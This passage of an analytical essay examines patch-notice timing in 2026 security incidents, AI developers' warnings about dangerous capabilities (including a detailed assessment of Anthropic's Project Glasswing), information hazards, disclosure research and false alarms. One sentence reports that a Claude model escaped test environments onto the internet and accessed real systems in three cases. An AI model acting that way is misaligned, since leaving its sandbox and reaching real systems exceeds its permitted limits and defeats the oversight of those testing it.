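PHP gave one day's notice again in November, before a release on 19 November that Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, expected to fix a further flaw. That flaw had become public on 23 October, two days after the first patches, so its details had been available to attackers for almost four weeks. Still, this notice was better than the one in October because it explained that the critical flaws affected only unusual setups. Paločková (2026), in *Alert*, passed this on to Czech universities and research institutes on the morning of the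 release. Administrators could judge how urgent the update was for them, and those with ordinary setups had no reason to stay up for it.

### Attackers need hours, owners need weeks

Two other cases in 2026 show that defenders now have much less time than they did with BlueKeep. WordPress released a patch for a critical flaw on 17 July. Patchstack, which sells protection for WordPress sites, recorded the first real attempts to exploit it about 90 minutes later. The fix had appeared in WordPress's public code 90 minutes before the release, so attackers had about three hours to study it. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild under 48 hours from patch to mass exploitation*, which draws on a different network of sensors, reports the first probe only the next morning and mass attacks about 16 hours after that.

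The two accounts are compatible. Attackers attacked some sites within 90 minutes, and most sites had somewhat longer, but less than two days. Owners can't know which group their site will be in.

In April, the makers of cPanel, which hosting companies use to manage their customers' websites, notified those companies of a serious flaw. According to R-fx Networks, which makes security tools for web servers, the patch came about four and a half hours after the notice, and a working exploit was public 27 hours after it. webhosting.today (2026) reports that attackers had been using the flaw for 64 days before the disclosure, and that the number of cPanel machines taking part in malicious activity rose from 146 on 30 April to 15,448 on 1 May.

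| 2026 case | What owners heard before the patch | What attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| cPanel, April | Notice to hosting companies about 4.5 hours earlier | Used the flaw for 64 days before disclosure; mass attacks within three days of the notice |
| WordPress, July | Nothing beyond the change in the public code | First attempts about 90 minutes after the patch |
| PHP, October | One day's notice, without details | First attempts four days before the patch; mass activity shortly after it |

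Most organisations repair their systems slowly. Verizon's 2026 breach report found that organisations had fully fixed 26% of known exploited flaws, with a median of 43 days to a full fix. CISA has published the list of these flaws since November 2021. Greene reports that organisations fix listed flaws 3.5 times faster than unlisted ones. Listing may explain some of the difference, but the listed flaws are also the most dangerous, and law or directive requires federal agencies to fix them, so owners would probably fix them sooner anyway.

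In June, CISA (2026) responded to the faster attacks with a directive that sets new deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix security flaws. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* explains that the deadlines depend on whether the system is open to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous combinations. According to Inside Privacy, CISA linked the change to AI, which helps people find more flaws and helps attackers use them sooner. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, announced that these services must follow matching rules by 7 December 2026.

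Three days is very fast compared with Verizon's figures, but the PHP case suggests that it can still be late. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 October that CISA had ordered agencies to fix the flaws by 29 October. That was eight days after the patch and 12 days after the first attempts. CISA issues such an order only once it has evidence of attacks, so the order can't come before them.

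### How much notice is enough

The lead time that a warning must provide depends on how long an owner needs and how soon the attackers arrive. Let P be the time an owner needs to prepare, which includes finding the affected machines, getting approval and assembling staff. Let I be the time to install the patch, and A the time between the patch's release and the first attack on that owner. If the owner starts preparing as soon as the notice arrives, the notice has to come at least

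N = P + I − A

before the patch. This works only if I is smaller than A, because nobody can install a patch before it exists. Take an organisation that needs three days to prepare and an hour to install.

| First attack on the organisation | Notice needed before the patch |
|---|---|
| 90 minutes after the patch (the earliest WordPress attempts) | 71.5 hours |
| 36 hours after the patch (roughly when mass attacks on WordPress began) | 37 hours |
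| Two weeks after the patch (Drupal in 2018) | None |

At the present speed of attacks, an organisation like this one should get a warning two or three days before the patch. PHP's one day of notice would have been too short, and the week that Drupal and OpenSSL gave would have been enough. But longer notice gives more time for leaks, which PHP suffered even while it was keeping the flaws secret. An organisation that needs eight hours to install a patch could not finish before an attacker who needs 90 minutes, however much notice it had. It would have to disconnect the system or filter the traffic until the patch was installed.

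No realistic notice can help an organisation that takes 43 days to patch. It needs someone else to act for it, as happened in several of the 2026 responses. WordPress forced automatic updates on sites that could accept them. Before the PHP release, the company behind the Laravel web framework arranged with the PHP Foundation to build the patched versions into its hosting services. Wordfence, a security company, gave its paying WordPress customers a protective filter on the day of the patch, but its free users had to wait 30 days, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). Filters are a stopgap. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* reports that attackers could evade nearly all of those published in the first hours.

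cPanel gives the clearest sign that a few intermediaries can make a large difference. A day after its first report, webhosting.today (2026) cited a count of hacked machines that were attacking others. It had fallen from 44,000 on 30 April to 3,540 on 3 May, as the major hosting companies finished patching. (The earlier figure of 146 for 30 April comes from a different monitoring system, so the two can't be combined.) Attackers may have moved some of their activity elsewhere, but a fall of 92% in three days is much faster than the owners of separate websites repaired theirs in any of the experiments.

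Patching does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Criminals had 64 days to enter cPanel systems before anyone published a warning. During the WordPress attacks, a researcher at the security firm watchTowr advised owners to look for signs of a break-in even if they had patched. When attackers may have entered before the warning, an advisory therefore needs to explain how to check for a break-in as well as how to update the system.

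## What happened when AI developers warned of dangerous capabilities?

Since 2019, AI developers have warned that models they have built or expect to build could help people spread propaganda, commit fraud, make biological weapons or break into computers. Their forecasts of what models would be able to do have mostly been correct. There is much less evidence that the warnings prevented harm, and most of it comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access to the model the company was warning about.

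### GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, but published only a small version. The company warned that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and phishing messages. By August OpenAI had released two larger versions, and it released the full model in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI staged the release to leave time between versions to study the risks and benefits.

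OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 named kinds of misuse but no date, target or likely culprit. Researchers were best able to act on it, and some did. When OpenAI announced the full model, it described a Cornell University survey in which people rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small increase between the last two was one reason OpenAI gave for releasing the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged that this was not good enough to use alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one text in 100 came from the model, only 16% of the texts it flagged would be the model's.

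The public got little more than advice to be more sceptical of what they read online. In the deepfake experiments, similarly general warnings made people more doubtful but no more accurate.

By November 2019 OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" of GPT-2. That doesn't show that withholding the model had worked, because several other organisations could already train similar ones. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought successful copies of GPT-2 had made it pointless to withhold the model, while others praised OpenAI for starting a discussion about how to publish such work. Fraudsters and propagandists did begin using AI-written text, but years later and with much better models. OpenAI's warning was right about the type of harm but came too early to help anyone prepare for a particular attack.

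### Voice Engine

OpenAI's next notable warning came in March 2024, when it described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company advised institutions to phase out voice authentication for bank accounts. It put off a wider release and shared the model with a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial.

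Banks could act on OpenAI's notice without help from their customers. But the notice gave no date by which voice checks would become unsafe, and OpenAI had no authority over banks. Sixteen months later, Altman was still warning banks about the same weakness, and at least one American lender was planning to introduce voiceprints nearly two years after the notice. Withholding Voice Engine did little to limit the danger because other companies already sold voice cloning. Criminals later used a cloned voice to rob Fideuram, though not by beating a voiceprint check.

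### OpenAI's two forecasts of 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it expected its coming models to reach "High" capability in biology. Under the company's safety framework, a "High" model could give real help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a known biological or chemical weapon. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as "High" as a precaution, although it had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level.

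In December 2025 OpenAI made a similar forecast about hacking. Its models' success rate in capture-the-flag contests, exercises in breaking into deliberately weak systems, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. The company said it would plan as though each new model could reach "High" in cybersecurity, meaning that the model could write working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems or give substantial help with a complex, stealthy intrusion. Two months later it gave that rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

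Both forecasts came true quickly, but they concerned OpenAI's own products, and OpenAI decided when a model had crossed the threshold. They also predicted capabilities rather than attacks, and neither identified a group likely to misuse the models or a system likely to be attacked.

OpenAI could do the most in response to its own warnings. It could train its models to refuse dangerous requests, monitor accounts and limit who could use the strongest features. In its December notice, it also said it planned to give vetted security professionals wider access, which could help defenders. A hospital or a city's emergency planners reading the June notice would learn that the risk was rising but not which biological agent to prepare for. Biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would be likely with or without a warning, so the absence of attacks can't show whether the warning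 helped.

### Mythos Preview: a warning with early access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a then-unreleased model, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three examples. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of a machine.

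The makers of all three programs had issued patches before the announcement. Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of other serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, but kept the details private. It predicted, without giving a date, that other developers would soon have models with the same abilities and that some might not use them safely. Members of the public could do little in response except install updates promptly.

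Anthropic therefore concentrated on people who could do more. It gave Mythos Preview to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to make the model generally available, so that defenders would have a head start. In June, Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that the company was extending the programme beyond the first partners. In October, Anthropic merged the programme into a scheme with three tiers of access for approved security professionals.

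The work ran along two tracks. Partners scanned their own software and fixed what they found. Anthropic scanned open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain, and then had to persuade other people to make the repairs. On this second track, a finding goes through several steps:

1. The model reports a possible flaw.
2. An outside security firm tries to reproduce it and rates how serious it is.
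3. Anthropic or the firm checks whether a fix already exists and writes to the maintainers.
4. The maintainers write and release a patch.
5. Anthropic publishes the details once the disclosure window closes.

Some maintainers asked to receive findings without the second step. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that it can later prove what it knew and when. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text. It reveals nothing about the flaw, but anyone can check it against the full report once the report is published.

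### The first six weeks

Anthropic reported its early results on 22 May, in *Project Glasswing: An initial update*. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

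The open-source results looked much worse. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6%, according to its public dashboard that day, whose wording is preserved by Openwall (2026), host of a mailing list for security specialists. The security writer Bruce Schneier was struck that almost none had a patch, according to a comment quoted on his page (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

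Timing explains part of this. Anthropic gave maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details, and it had launched the project only 45 days earlier. The company also said that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only bugs already patched, so it will rise as the slower fixes are finished. Some maintainers also release fixes without announcing them, so Anthropic had to search for patches itself and probably missed some.

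Anthropic's third reason was a shortage of people. Several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked the company to send reports more slowly. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 serious flaws that it had not yet managed to report. By contrast, companies using Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sold for checking their own code, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They owned the software and could assign staff to it. For the open-source flaws, Anthropic depended on volunteers in other organisations, much as the researchers had depended on the website owners they emailed.

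### What the ledger shows by November

Anthropic's public ledger (2026) can be used to check whether timing alone explains the early figure. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted the ledger's entries in early September for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws.

| Open-source findings | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
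| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of those reported | 6% | about 18% | 12% |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

The number of patches rose by half in the autumn, but the share of reports that led to a patch fell because Anthropic had more than doubled the number of reports and maintainers had had little time to deal with the new ones. The simple percentage therefore depends as much on when the reports were sent as on how well maintainers responded. A fairer measure would be how many of the reports sent in a given month led to a patch within 90 days.

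The published totals don't allow that calculation, but they do set a limit. By 20 August, 90 days had passed for every report that Anthropic had sent by 22 May. Suppose that all 629 patches known in November belonged to those first 1,596 reports, which is very unlikely. Then

629 ÷ 1,596 = 39%

and three in five of the early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share must be worse, unless Anthropic has since struck out many of the early reports as duplicates. Timing was a fair explanation in May, but it can't explain most of the gap in November.

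Anthropic has also missed its own deadlines. Garrity wrote in July that more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure date without Anthropic publishing their details. In November the company acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some serious flaws were still unpublished after the 90-day limit, and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

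For reports sent from January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest. It argues that AI can now help write fixes, and that a flaw found by one model will probably not stay secret for three months because another model will find it. Garrity's September count gives the second argument some support, since maintainers had already patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. It is unclear how maintainers who could not keep up with 90 days will manage with 30. Anthropic says it will agree on a pace with each project before sending many reports and will suggest a patch where it can.

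### VulnCheck's criticism

On 9 November, VulnCheck published a harsher assessment, also by Patrick Garrity. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared 37,966 findings with 217 fixes and called the result "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026) reported the figures to a wider audience in Infosecurity Magazine, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

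VulnCheck's figure of 217 is accurate but undercounts repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's numbers with Anthropic's dashboard and found that the 217 includes only patched flaws also marked "fixed" in the ledger, whereas the dashboard counts all 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. The choice of count also affects the trend. Between September and November, VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes, while the dashboard total rose by 208.

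The patch rate should also be calculated from the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, not from all 37,966 that the models flagged, because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard of. Of the reported flaws, 12% have a patch, compared with under 2% of all findings. The low share of findings reported is a fair criticism of Anthropic, which says that human checking limits its pace, but it is a different criticism from saying that the reports don't lead to repairs.

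Other parts of VulnCheck's case are stronger. Anthropic advertises that 94.2% of its findings are real, but that figure covers only the 6,376 that outside firms had checked, about a sixth of the total. The figure also counts a flaw as real if somebody had already reported it or if the maintainer does not intend to fix it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without that independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used data-transfer program, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity.

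The models' severity ratings are also too high. Among findings that both had rated by September, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while maintainers put 51.3%. If the same held for the partners' findings, the 10,000 serious flaws of May would be closer to 5,600. But the partners may have rated their own flaws more strictly, so this is only a rough estimate.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company removed many reports from its totals in November because they described the same bug as another of its findings. VulnCheck had counted two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. Each duplicate took up a maintainer's time if Anthropic had already sent it.

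Both critics have a commercial interest. VulnCheck ends its review by promoting its data, and Cornelißen runs a small scanning service that competes on careful checking. Still, their numbers can be verified in the ledger, while no one can verify the partners' 10,000. When Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own code, nothing appears in public, so the public can't see the larger and probably more successful part of the project.

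### Did Glasswing prevent attacks?

A patch prevents harm only if owners install it and attackers would otherwise have used the flaw. Anthropic's dashboard covers neither condition. The slow installation described in the previous section also applies to these patches.

Anthropic offers one example of harm avoided. Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic does not name the bank or explain what the bank's existing checks would have caught. The example also does not involve software flaws.

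The best independent data come from VulnCheck, which tracks the flaws that attackers use. By November, attackers had exploited two (0.45%) of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck could attribute to Anthropic. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a general rate of about 1.4%. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about six of the 442.

Garrity takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that maintainers closed the holes before attackers found them, as the project intended. Neither conclusion follows from the data, because many of the 442 flaws had been public for only a few months, and attackers who do use a flaw typically take weeks or months to start. A third of the flaws that attackers began exploiting in the first half of 2026 were in website management software, while many on Anthropic's list are in programs such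 as Wireshark and LibreOffice, which would attract fewer attackers anyway.

The comparison also doesn't test Anthropic's prediction, which was that criminals with an equally capable model would find and use flaws of their own, not that they would exploit the particular flaws it had found. The relevant evidence is therefore the total number of attacks. In the first half of 2026, about 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in the first halves of 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had risen sharply. But among exploited flaws, the median delay after publication fell from 120 days to 80. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, concluded that most AI-enabled attacks in those six months extended existing methods.

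The wave had not arrived by June, but these figures don't show that the warning held it back, because models as strong as Mythos Preview were still restricted for most of that time. A better test will come as comparable models spread, and VulnCheck's half-year figures will be a useful baseline.

Some harm came from a developer's own safety tests, which Glasswing's warning about criminals with powerful models had not prepared anyone for. Anthropic's *Security* page lists three cases, disclosed in July, in which a Claude model got out of a test environment onto the internet and accessed real systems. It also lists a September report on eight months of attempts to misuse Claude that the company says it disrupted.

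Anthropic could produce better evidence from its own backlog. Since it can't report every confirmed flaw at once, it could randomize the order among flaws of equal severity, then compare those reported early with those reported late. It could count how often somebody else found a flaw before its maintainer had a patch, when an attacker could have found it too. This would work better than counting exploited flaws, which are too rare. If Anthropic split the 827 flaws waiting in May in half, the general rate of exploitation implies about six exploited flaws in each group, too few to detect even a 50% drop in exploitation. Outsiders could use the hashes in the ledger to check the result.

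The open letter that more than 100 companies issued on 27 August 2026 contains no measurable targets, so unlike the ledger, it gives critics nothing to count. Outsiders could not distinguish a company that signed it and changed nothing from one that cut its patching time in half.

### The cryptography warnings

In late November and early December 2026, AI developers published some discoveries about encryption and withheld others. Most encryption now in use relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as factoring a very large number. A future quantum computer could solve them, so governments have approved replacements, known as post-quantum standards, based on different problems, mostly involving high-dimensional grids called lattices.

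On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, including a new quantum attack on some structured versions of them. Because the papers were public, others could check them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), a panel of cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack did not break the American standards and advised organisations to keep switching to them.

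Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners of national security systems to speed up the same switch. The agency referred to recent discoveries by AI companies that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the systems or describe the discoveries (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). That evening eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They asked organisations to move as soon as possible but set no deadline.

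Readers received conflicting signals about how worried to be. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common older systems. British officials saw no immediate threat. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that American officials made the same assessment and that researchers expected attacks to improve. On 3 December, Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

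The timing probably added to the confusion. Within three days, people heard that AI had found a new attack on lattice problems and that they should hurry to adopt standards based on lattices. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI did not publicly separate the two until 5 December, when they explained in a joint statement that researchers at each company had independently found weaknesses in older cryptography while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had told the government promptly, but they withheld their methods and the dates of discovery from the public.

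Unlike the notices about GPT-2 or biology, this warning included a clear instruction, and a replacement already existed. Makers of browsers, operating systems and cloud services are best placed to follow it because they can switch millions of users at once. Ordinary users mostly need to install updates.

What the warning lacked was a way to judge the urgency. Cryptographers often use a simple inequality associated with Michele Mosca. Let M be the time an organisation needs to finish switching, S the time its information has to stay secret, and B the time until an attacker can break the old encryption. The information is at risk if

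M + S > B

because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have the means. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this. Take a hospital that needs four years to switch and whose records must stay secret for ten. It has a problem if the old encryption fails within 14 years. If it switches in six months, it has a problem only if the encryption fails within ten and a half. But no switch can protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

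Owners can estimate M and S themselves, but outsiders can't tell whether the companies' withheld findings shortened B by decades or hardly at all. They have to trust the people who know, as European governments had to when American officials described Russian plots without publishing the evidence.

The developers' behaviour is the most informative public clue to how seriously they take their warning. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their systems to new security several years from now. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems moved earlier. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) gave this change as much prominence as the withholding. A company is unlikely to compress years of engineering into months without a serious reason, though these two also have an interest in appearing to take their own warning seriously.

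Their date is also one of the few commitments in this record that outsiders can check. Researchers can scan public servers to see which kinds of encryption they accept, as they did after Heartbleed. If they start now and repeat the scan each month, they can see whether the switch speeds up after 2 December. A faster switch would suggest that the warning had an effect but would not prove it, because there is no unwarned group for comparison and quantum computers had already given everyone a reason to move.

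## Can a warning help attackers, and what does a false alarm cost?

In December 2021, programmers publicly discussed how to contain Log4Shell, a serious flaw in software that many companies use to keep logs. That discussion showed attackers where to look and led to attacks long before ordinary users had a formal notice or a fix, as Pauley, Barford and McDaniel recount in *The CVE Wayback Machine* (2023). A false warning can also do harm if it frightens people into supporting bad policies or teaches them to ignore the next warning.

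### What a warning gives away

The risk of helping attackers is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody to cause it. The risk can come from details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus (a data hazard), or from a general idea (an idea hazard), which may be all that a skilled person needs. Sometimes just proving that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed at it.

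Drawing attention to information can help attackers even when the information is already public, a risk known as an attention hazard. Attackers have many possible ways to do harm and must search for the effective ones, so someone who points out a country's greatest weaknesses shortens that search.

By these definitions, the cryptography statements of December 2026 posed an idea hazard, but they avoided a data hazard because Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods. A warning about a common fraud carries at most an attention hazard, because criminals invented it. Guo and colleagues measured a hazard in between, in which their guide to persuasion made AI-written falsehoods slightly more convincing.

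Bostrom also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom catalogues the hazards but does not estimate how often they do harm or how they compare with the benefits of openness.

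### Do attacks rise after publication?

Software flaws provide the best evidence, because researchers can record attacks before and after an announcement. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, started from a model of an attacker's choice. An attacker can make up to κ attempts on machines chosen at random. A share n of all machines has the flaw, and owners have repaired a share θ of those. Each success earns the attacker ρ, each attempt costs c, and obtaining a working exploit costs C₀. Attacking pays only if

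κ[ρn(1 − θ) − c] > C₀

Publication raises θ because owners start to repair their machines, but it also lowers C₀ and tells more attackers that the flaw exists. Suppose an attacker can make 10,000 attempts for free, 2% of machines have the flaw, and each success earns $50. If an exploit costs $4,000, the attack stops being profitable once owners have repaired 60% of the vulnerable machines. If publication cuts that cost to $1,000, the attack stays profitable until they have repaired 90%.

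The model doesn't determine which effect is larger, so Arora and colleagues counted attacks on 14 decoy computers during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Decoys have no legitimate users, which makes attacks easy to recognise. The team compared the change in attacks on each of 328 flaws with the change for flaws whose status stayed the same.

| Event | Change in attacks per decoy per day (standard error) |
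|---|---|
| Someone publishes a secret flaw without a patch | +0.74 (0.33) |
| The maker releases a patch for a published flaw | −0.48 (0.24) |
| The maker publishes a flaw and its patch together | +0.25 (0.20) |

By this comparison, publishing a flaw before anyone could repair it was the most harmful choice. But the estimates are fragile. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, and in one of the team's regressions, patching a published flaw increased attacks by 0.17 a day instead of reducing them. When the team allowed for the time since each patch came out, patching a published flaw reduced attacks again.

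The study also showed that attackers learn from patches. On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication when there was no patch and 16 days after when there was one. In 2026, attackers targeting WordPress needed about 90 minutes.

Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra had far more data, 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (2016), they compare coordinated disclosure with full disclosure, in which the finder tells everyone at once without waiting for the software's maker. They found that attacks began and ended sooner after full disclosure, and that the total number was about the same. They take the earlier end as a sign that full disclosure also sped up defences, since attackers drop a method that no longer works.

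The same number of attacks can do more harm if they come early, when more machines are unrepaired. Full disclosure also spread attacks to a larger share of potential targets, according to the abstract of *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, the journal article behind their summary. The effect was larger in periods when finders reported many flaws. Attackers may deliberately choose these periods, when security staff have too much to do.

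Paying for private reports seems to do better than either approach. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, studied two years of alerts and found that flaws disclosed through such markets were less likely to be exploited. Attacks on those flaws also reached fewer targets and were attempted less often. The flaws that researchers sell may differ from the ones they give away, so the market may not explain all of the reduction.

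The newest test, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), used the international catalogue of published vulnerabilities to follow 13 large American firms in Project Glasswing. Compared with Chinese technology firms, which could not use the project's AI model, they more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. If publishing flaws mainly helped attackers, attacks should have risen too.

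Attacks did not rise measurably. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month, and that share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. But the number exploited stayed at about 6.5 a month, so the share fell mostly because the total number of flaws grew. Mosk calls the fall suggestive rather than established. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

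Other people did use the extra disclosures to publish exploit code. Relative to a comparison group of large non-Chinese firms, the number of Glasswing firms' flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly as much as disclosures did. There was no corresponding rise in attacks, as one would expect if criminals can exploit only a limited number of flaws and pick the most profitable. They may be able to exploit more once they have models like Mythos.

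### Attackers often know already

A warning gives no new information to attackers who already know about the flaw. In the decoy data, unpublished flaws drew an average of 0.55 attacks per decoy per day, compared with 0.45 for published flaws without a patch and 0.07 for patched ones. A few heavily attacked flaws dominate these averages, but they show that some attackers knew about flaws before the public did.

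Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, researchers at the antivirus company Symantec, searched records from 11 million computers for flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. They found 18, and The Register (2012) reported that 11 of these attacks had previously gone undetected. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times.

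This result supports both sides of the argument, because secrecy had left the victims exposed for most of a year and publication then brought in many new attackers. The rise in attack volume overstates the rise in harm, because many of the later attempts would have hit machines that their owners had already repaired. Owners also need to know about a flaw before they can do anything about it, even disconnect the machine.

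Delay does further harm when attackers are already using the flaw. Pauley and colleagues used about 300 constantly changing decoy servers to record attacks on 63 flaws between 2021 and 2023. In half of the cases, they saw attacks more than 30 days before CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. They found that with coordinated disclosure, defences were ready before attacks more often than chance would predict, but less often than earlier research had suggested. They recommend telling the makers of intrusion filters about flaws earlier, since filters are quicker to install than patches.

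All of these studies depend on knowing when attacks began, and that date is often unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, traced the dates behind 3,756 exploited flaws. For 2,401 of them, the earliest evidence was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and catalogues often add old flaws in batches. A researcher who treats those days as the start of the attacks will conclude that attackers waited for publication, when the attacks may have begun years earlier. Decoys and intrusion alerts avoid this error, though decoys miss attacks aimed at specific victims.

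### Warnings that do not come true

A false alarm need not be a mistake. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, a person should take it whenever the chance p of the attack satisfies

p > C / L

If calling a relative back to check a request for money takes $2 worth of time and a voice-clone fraud would cost $2,000, the call is worthwhile when more than one in 1,000 such requests is fake. People can therefore accept many false alarms, as long as they keep responding to the true ones.

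Tornado forecasting has the longest record on whether false alarms make people stop heeding warnings. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm ratios, allowing for other differences. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher, depending on the area and period used to calculate the ratio. False alarms led to about as many deaths as longer notice prevented, so forecasters could not reduce casualties by warning more readily.

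The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reports that almost 80% of the tornado warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false. The meteorologist James Spann had "no doubt" that people died in the 2011 tornadoes because of the high false-alarm ratio. His certainty goes beyond the evidence, because nobody can know what residents would have done after fewer false alarms.

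Evidence on how people respond, however, suggests that false alarms may not lead them to ignore later warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) compares four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States with the false-alarm ratios of their counties. Residents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and a county's actual ratio did not predict whether people took shelter. If people don't notice false alarms, the alarms are unlikely to make them complacent.

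The casualty study measures harm, while the surveys rely on what people say they do. Places with many false alarms may also differ in ways the casualty study did not capture. Together, the study and the surveys suggest that false alarms can cause harm but don't automatically destroy trust.

Warnings of AI-enabled attacks are harder to score than tornado warnings, because a warning that deters the attacker looks like a false alarm. Terror alerts have the same problem. The five-colour scale that the United States used from 2002 to 2011 also never fell below its middle level, "elevated", and a warning that never ends can't be counted as true or false. The government replaced the scale with alerts that have an expiry date.

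### The election warnings of 2024

The most prominent false alarm about AI so far concerned the 2024 elections, when nearly half of the world's population could vote. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects the forecasts, which included a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and a remark that anybody who wasn't worried wasn't paying attention. The public was also worried about AI being used to create fake content, with 84% of people in an eight-country survey expressing concern.

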